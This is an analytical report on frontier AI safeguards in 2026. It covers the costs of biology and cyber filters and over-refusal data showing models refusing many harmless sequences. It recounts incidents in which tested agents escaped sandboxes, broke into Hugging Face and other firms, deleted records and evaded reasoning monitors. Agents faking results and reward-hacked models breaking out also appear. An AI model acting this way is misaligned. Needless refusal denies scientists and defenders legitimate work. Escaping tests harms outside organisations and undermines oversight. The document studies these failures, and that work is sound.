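OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some people doing beneficial work. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an earlier model. In Nigeria, a researcher who wanted to answer the government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine tried ChatGPT, Claude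 and DeepSeek as guides to an established design method, and was left wondering whether such systems could ever recognise a good intention.

Refusals also vary widely among models from one company. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, records how often three Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of harmless ones, while Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. Sonnet 5 therefore refused more than five times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8 with no clear gain in caution, because the difference on toxins is within the margin of error. Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing in either group.

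Anthropic's experience suggests how much a blocked scientist might lose. Its protein designers completed some parts of the drug design process about ten times faster with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. Scientists outside the company whose questions went to an Opus model still got help, but from a less capable model.

Defenders of computer systems face a similar loss. OpenAI accepts that no system can guarantee to prevent all cybersecurity misuse without severely affecting defensive work. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because Fable 5's filters redirected those tasks to Opus 4.8. A security team without special access therefore paid for the newest model but got the previous model's help with its most important work.

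### Weaker models, narrower filters and vetted users

Sending a request to a weaker model makes each false positive less costly, though it doesn't reduce their number. In the earlier example, if a somewhat worse answer costs the user 50 cents instead of $5, the total cost falls from $25,000 to $2,500. A developer can then use a much broader filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Switching to a weaker model works well for someone asking about a blood test, but badly for someone whose project needs the strongest model.

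Narrower filters have helped the same people most. After Anthropic's August update, Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and repeated the restriction that month when it announced new support for scientists.

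Security professionals did somewhat better. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the cyber filter on Opus 5 was triggered less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, said users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session, partly because the model could now look for software flaws. The filters still redirected requests to write exploits or do penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems.

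These professionals can apply for vetted access to bypass the filters. Under the 2025 safeguards, Anthropic manually checked whether an organisation was legitimate, complied with its policies and kept information secure. OpenAI considers similar factors in its programme for life scientists, and accepts only selected institutions that already have a service agreement with it.

Vetting can remove many false positives at once, but only for people who are accepted. In September, Anthropic's access programme for its strongest biology model, developed with the US government, had just enrolled its first participants. Anthropic planned to extend access, but it was then limited to a set of US organisations, so a laboratory like the one in Nigeria would have had to wait.

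Credentials also don't reliably show what someone intends. The people in the five cases Gounder discusses were scientists. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in Tom's Guide, adds that someone can divide a large project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. Developers therefore have reason to keep monitoring the people they approve.

Monitoring can reduce customers' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become closely related. Three months later, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data on the customer's own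 cloud infrastructure, and let eligible customers opt out of the 30-day retention until the system was ready.

### Do provisional safeguards end?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company could return Claude Opus 4 to the ordinary standard if further testing showed that the model didn't need the stricter one. No test settled whether it did, so Anthropic kept the protections. Google DeepMind also kept its biology safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

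Developers have relaxed safeguards in other ways. Anthropic narrowed its filters and adopted new data rules, and OpenAI resumed paused research once it met the new security standard. In these cases, the companies had found a less burdensome way to protect against the same danger, but had not concluded that the danger was smaller than they first thought.

Incentives may explain part of the pattern. A pause in training costs the developer money every day, so managers want to end it. A biology filter uses perhaps 1% of the developer's computing, and scientists bear most of the remaining burden. As filters need less computing, the developer has even less reason to ask whether it still needs them. Customers who complain or leave put some pressure on the developer, which may be why Anthropic moved fastest on everyday medical questions and ordinary programming.

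### What one developer can afford alone

Anthropic judged in February 2026 that it had put its 2025 safeguards in place on its own "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It was much less confident about higher levels, and thought the protections in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. Governments were giving priority to competitiveness and growth, and inconclusive tests made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat their purpose, so it rewrote the policy.

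The rewrite removed Anthropic's commitment to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that this commitment had never been absolute. The original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

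Anthropic's old policy started from strong future protections, which the company could lower if its competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker protections and adds to them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective measures when it could do so at a comparable cost.

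Anthropic feared that less careful developers would set the pace, and argued that a company that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research. It also wanted to remove the pressure on staff to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold.

Critics reply that a pause could have helped solve the collective problem. If a leading company stopped work at great cost to itself, governments and competitors would have strong evidence that it believed its own warnings. Anthropic can now report that the risk is unacceptable and release the model anyway, which Williams and Freund expect to have much less effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They argue that if Anthropic thinks only collective action will work, it should press harder for regulation.

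Williams and Freund were nevertheless fairly favourable. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep the promise and later use the exception. Their argument about honesty is persuasive, but the change still makes advance safeguards less dependable at the levels where they would matter most. Nine months later, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models without the old commitment. But if a company never promised to pause, outsiders have little basis for objecting when it ends the pause.

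A developer's safeguard protects only against misuse of that developer's models. Suppose 40% of would-be attackers prefer one company's models, its filter stops 90% of them, and half of the blocked attackers switch to an equally capable model without a filter. Total misuse falls by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 18%, but the company and its customers still bear the filter's full cost. If every comparable model had a filter this good, and switching models didn't help attackers, misuse would fall by 90%.

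Soon after Anthropic launched Fable 5, researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the technology news site DIGIT reports that Anthropic noted other models could find the same flaw, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. The suspension therefore took useful tools away from customers without preventing attackers from finding that flaw.

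A developer therefore has the strongest case for acting alone when its model is well ahead of the others. While no other model has the dangerous ability, attackers stopped by the filter can't get the same help elsewhere. Once an unprotected model catches up, the filter prevents less harm but still blocks as much of the work of biologists and security teams. The developer should then reconsider whether the harm prevented justifies the work lost.

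Cheap measures such as classifiers can pass that test even when they prevent only a fraction of misuse. Security against the most capable states, or a long halt in development, is much harder for one company to justify if its competitors don't do the same. Developers and governments would need to agree on common rules for those measures before a model makes them urgent, and negotiations can easily take longer than the few months between frontier models.

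## What did the 2026 security incidents show about waiting for harm?

Developers put their biology filters in place before any known attack, but they added some of their protections against hacking only after models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. These break-ins are the best available test of waiting for harm and then correcting the mistake. They are only a partial test, because the developers already had strong safeguards on the models they sold, but not the same protection around models they were still testing.

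### The break-ins

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models ran as agents, separate copies that each work through a task. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents took part, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

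Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. Staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told law enforcement. At that point they did not know whose models had carried out the attack.

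OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It linked its models to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic reported in September that the model had also deleted records. In another case, Mythos 5 ran code on 15 outside systems and got into a security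 company's infrastructure. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta did not name the company, and Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called its statement "very brief and vague". Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

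Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, but the public learned of it only in September, from a Wall Street Journal report that also appeared in The Straits Times as *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini took no information. Irregular, an outside firm, built the test, as well as those in which Claude attacked real companies.

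The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert. In the most serious case, a maintainer of a piece of public software refused malicious code that an agent was pressing them to accept.

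### What OpenAI had not covered

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them on many of its frontier training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work. But it had not extended them to all training and test runs in which models used tools, and they were not running on the tests that led to the break-in.

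Those tests also lacked the protections on OpenAI's public models, because the company wanted to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks hacking, but not to leave out monitoring, since a monitor that stops a model only when it leaves the test need not lower the model's score.

People had also seen warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the system without understanding what the earlier observation meant. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by 11 July agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

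Afterwards, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly, restricted internet access and reduced standing privileges, so that one compromised system would be less likely to expose others. It also required monitoring for all training and tests with tools that involved models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar changes, including a classifier that blocks an attempt to leave a test before the action runs. Both companies stopped work while they made the changes:

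| Developer | Work stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From July; some resumed under new controls, others were still waiting on 26 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
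| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | From 23 July; internal tests stopped briefly, and outside tests had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August |

OpenAI has given no cost estimate for these measures except for monitoring. Its suspicions about Astra were a second reason for the August pauses, although OpenAI says Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

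The September pause followed a new lapse, in which another research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

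### Why waiting looks like a mistake

Fortune (2026) noted on 22 July that safety researchers and policy analysts had been warning of something like this for years. OpenAI also had reason for concern, since it had planned from December 2025 as though each new model could be rated High in cybersecurity capability. A company that tests whether a model can break into well-defended systems should allow for the possibility that the model will escape the test. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) calls the developers' procedures "dangerously inadequate to prevent foreseeable harm".

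AISI similarly admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved.

The lead-time argument hardly applies to the monitors, because OpenAI had already built them and was using them elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, which nobody did with the warning in May. Still, an extra day would have given staff a good chance to stop the tests.

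Outsiders bore much of the harm. Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock to clean up after an experiment they had not agreed to. Trial and error is easier to defend when the people who take a risk also bear the consequences. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argues that the US government "cannot wait for a more consequential incident" before it sets standards for testing, containment and disclosure.

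Adding the safeguards late also made the developers stop work. OpenAI would have had to pay for isolation and monitoring whenever it introduced them, so what waiting added was the idle time, the investigation and the damage to others. Waiting also saved OpenAI some months of monitoring costs, but these were probably small by comparison.

### What the developers learned from the failures

A defender of trial and error can point out that the harm was limited. The known damage was exposed data, deleted records, stolen credentials and repair work, far below what OpenAI calls severe. *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar), from the security company Sophos, argues, reassuringly, that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome.

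Developers also learned from the failures what their forecasts had missed. Safety frameworks had focused on criminals who misuse a released model or steal its weights, but here the models did the damage during testing, with no criminal involved. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring to improve security, but by its own account that effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Wildavsky expected this kind of wrong guess from anyone who tries to anticipate danger.

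Anthropic got no warning from its pre-release tests either. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. At first it described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It has since added tests for both faults.

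Existing safeguards even hindered the victim, Hugging Face. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines.

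The organizations corrected problems fairly quickly once they knew what had happened. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, and Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it began its review. Anthropic also learned from OpenAI's failure, as Wildavsky would have hoped.

Developers can learn from an error only if they notice it. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. All four of its incidents came from tests by the same outside firm, which had mistakenly left internet access open, so if Anthropic had noticed the first, it could probably have prevented the other three. Google's silence is a related problem, which the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises. OpenAI's disclosure was detailed but still limited. The company asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning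 in May, and it did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

The corrections were also incomplete. OpenAI had another lapse in September. When Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's situation in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so in roughly 30%.

Both readings therefore support setting up monitoring in advance, since even a developer that means to correct problems only as they appear needs it to notice them. The incidents give less support to safeguards that depend on a precise forecast of what will go wrong, because the forecasts missed so much.

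### What a quiet year reveals about biology

In biology, the developers introduced safeguards before any harm was observed, and no AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon is publicly known. The absence of a known attack is only weak evidence that the safeguards worked or that they were unnecessary.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that without a filter it would have a 10% chance of leading to an attack each year, and a 50% chance that it adds no danger. A filter that prevents nine in ten attacks would reduce the dangerous model's yearly chance to 1%. With the filter, a year without an attack lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 49.7%, and ten such years lower it to 47.5%. Without the filter, ten years without an attack would lower it to about 26%.

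A good filter therefore removes most of the evidence of whether it was needed. A year without an attack is also weak evidence of how well the filter works. If the model is dangerous, the chance of such a year is 99% with this filter and 90% with a useless one.

In hacking, by contrast, the developers now know that their models can do damage without safeguards, because they have seen other people's systems damaged. Waiting for a pandemic to learn the same thing in biology would be unacceptable, so the evidence there has to come from events that fall short of an attack.

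### Evidence short of an attack

Blocked attempts are the most obvious source of evidence, because many more people may try to get help than would succeed. If a dangerous model attracted an average of five serious attempts a year, the chance of a year with none would be less than 1%. The five cases of worrying research by scientists in Anthropic's September threat report are evidence of this kind. They suggest that the filters and monitors have something to detect, but they don't establish that the scientists wanted to hurt anyone or would have succeeded with Claude's full help.

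Developers could make such counts more informative by planting realistic but harmless attempts in their traffic to measure what share the monitors miss. For each real attempt, experts could also judge how much an unfiltered answer would have helped the person. Without this information, a rise in the count could mean that more people are trying or that the monitors have improved.

Near misses, in which a safeguard fails but no serious harm follows, reveal weaknesses that a count of successful blocks would not show. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the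 worst ones. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but that number is hard to interpret until someone separates the trivial incidents from the serious ones.

In biology, Anthropic had a near miss when it accidentally failed to run its classifiers on its contractors' roughly 133 million conversations. If one in a million had been a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, there would have been about 133 such attempts, but Anthropic's search found nothing clearly concerning. This is some evidence that attempts are rare. However, the contractors were paid to do assigned work, so they may differ greatly from the people a filter is meant to stop, and the search could have missed a careful attacker.

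Comparing protected models with unprotected ones can show more about whether a safeguard works, and both companies published such comparisons for hacking in 2026. OpenAI repeated the kind of test that led to the break-in and found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic checked its safeguards against records of its three main incidents and found that Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked all three.

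A newer set of Anthropic's monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. In August, Fortune (2026) raised a related doubt about OpenAI's monitoring, noting that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. A year without alerts from such a monitor would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

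Anthropic also tested whether its precautions in training had prevented something worse. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, the kind it tries to find and remove. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of the precautions, because Anthropic used only exercises it knew to be flawed, while a less careful developer would train on a mix of flawed and sound ones. Still, it allowed Anthropic to compare models trained with and without these exercises, which a year without incidents would not have done.

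Biology has no equally direct comparison, because researchers cannot let an unprotected model help with a real attack. Open-weight models will provide a rough one as they catch up, since some refuse almost nothing. If they match the models that developers now protect, and years pass without more attempts or attacks, the danger was probably smaller than the developers feared. If attackers move to the open models, the clean record of hosted models may have little to do with their filters. Researchers would therefore need to look for attempts across all models, including those on private machines, where no developer can see them.
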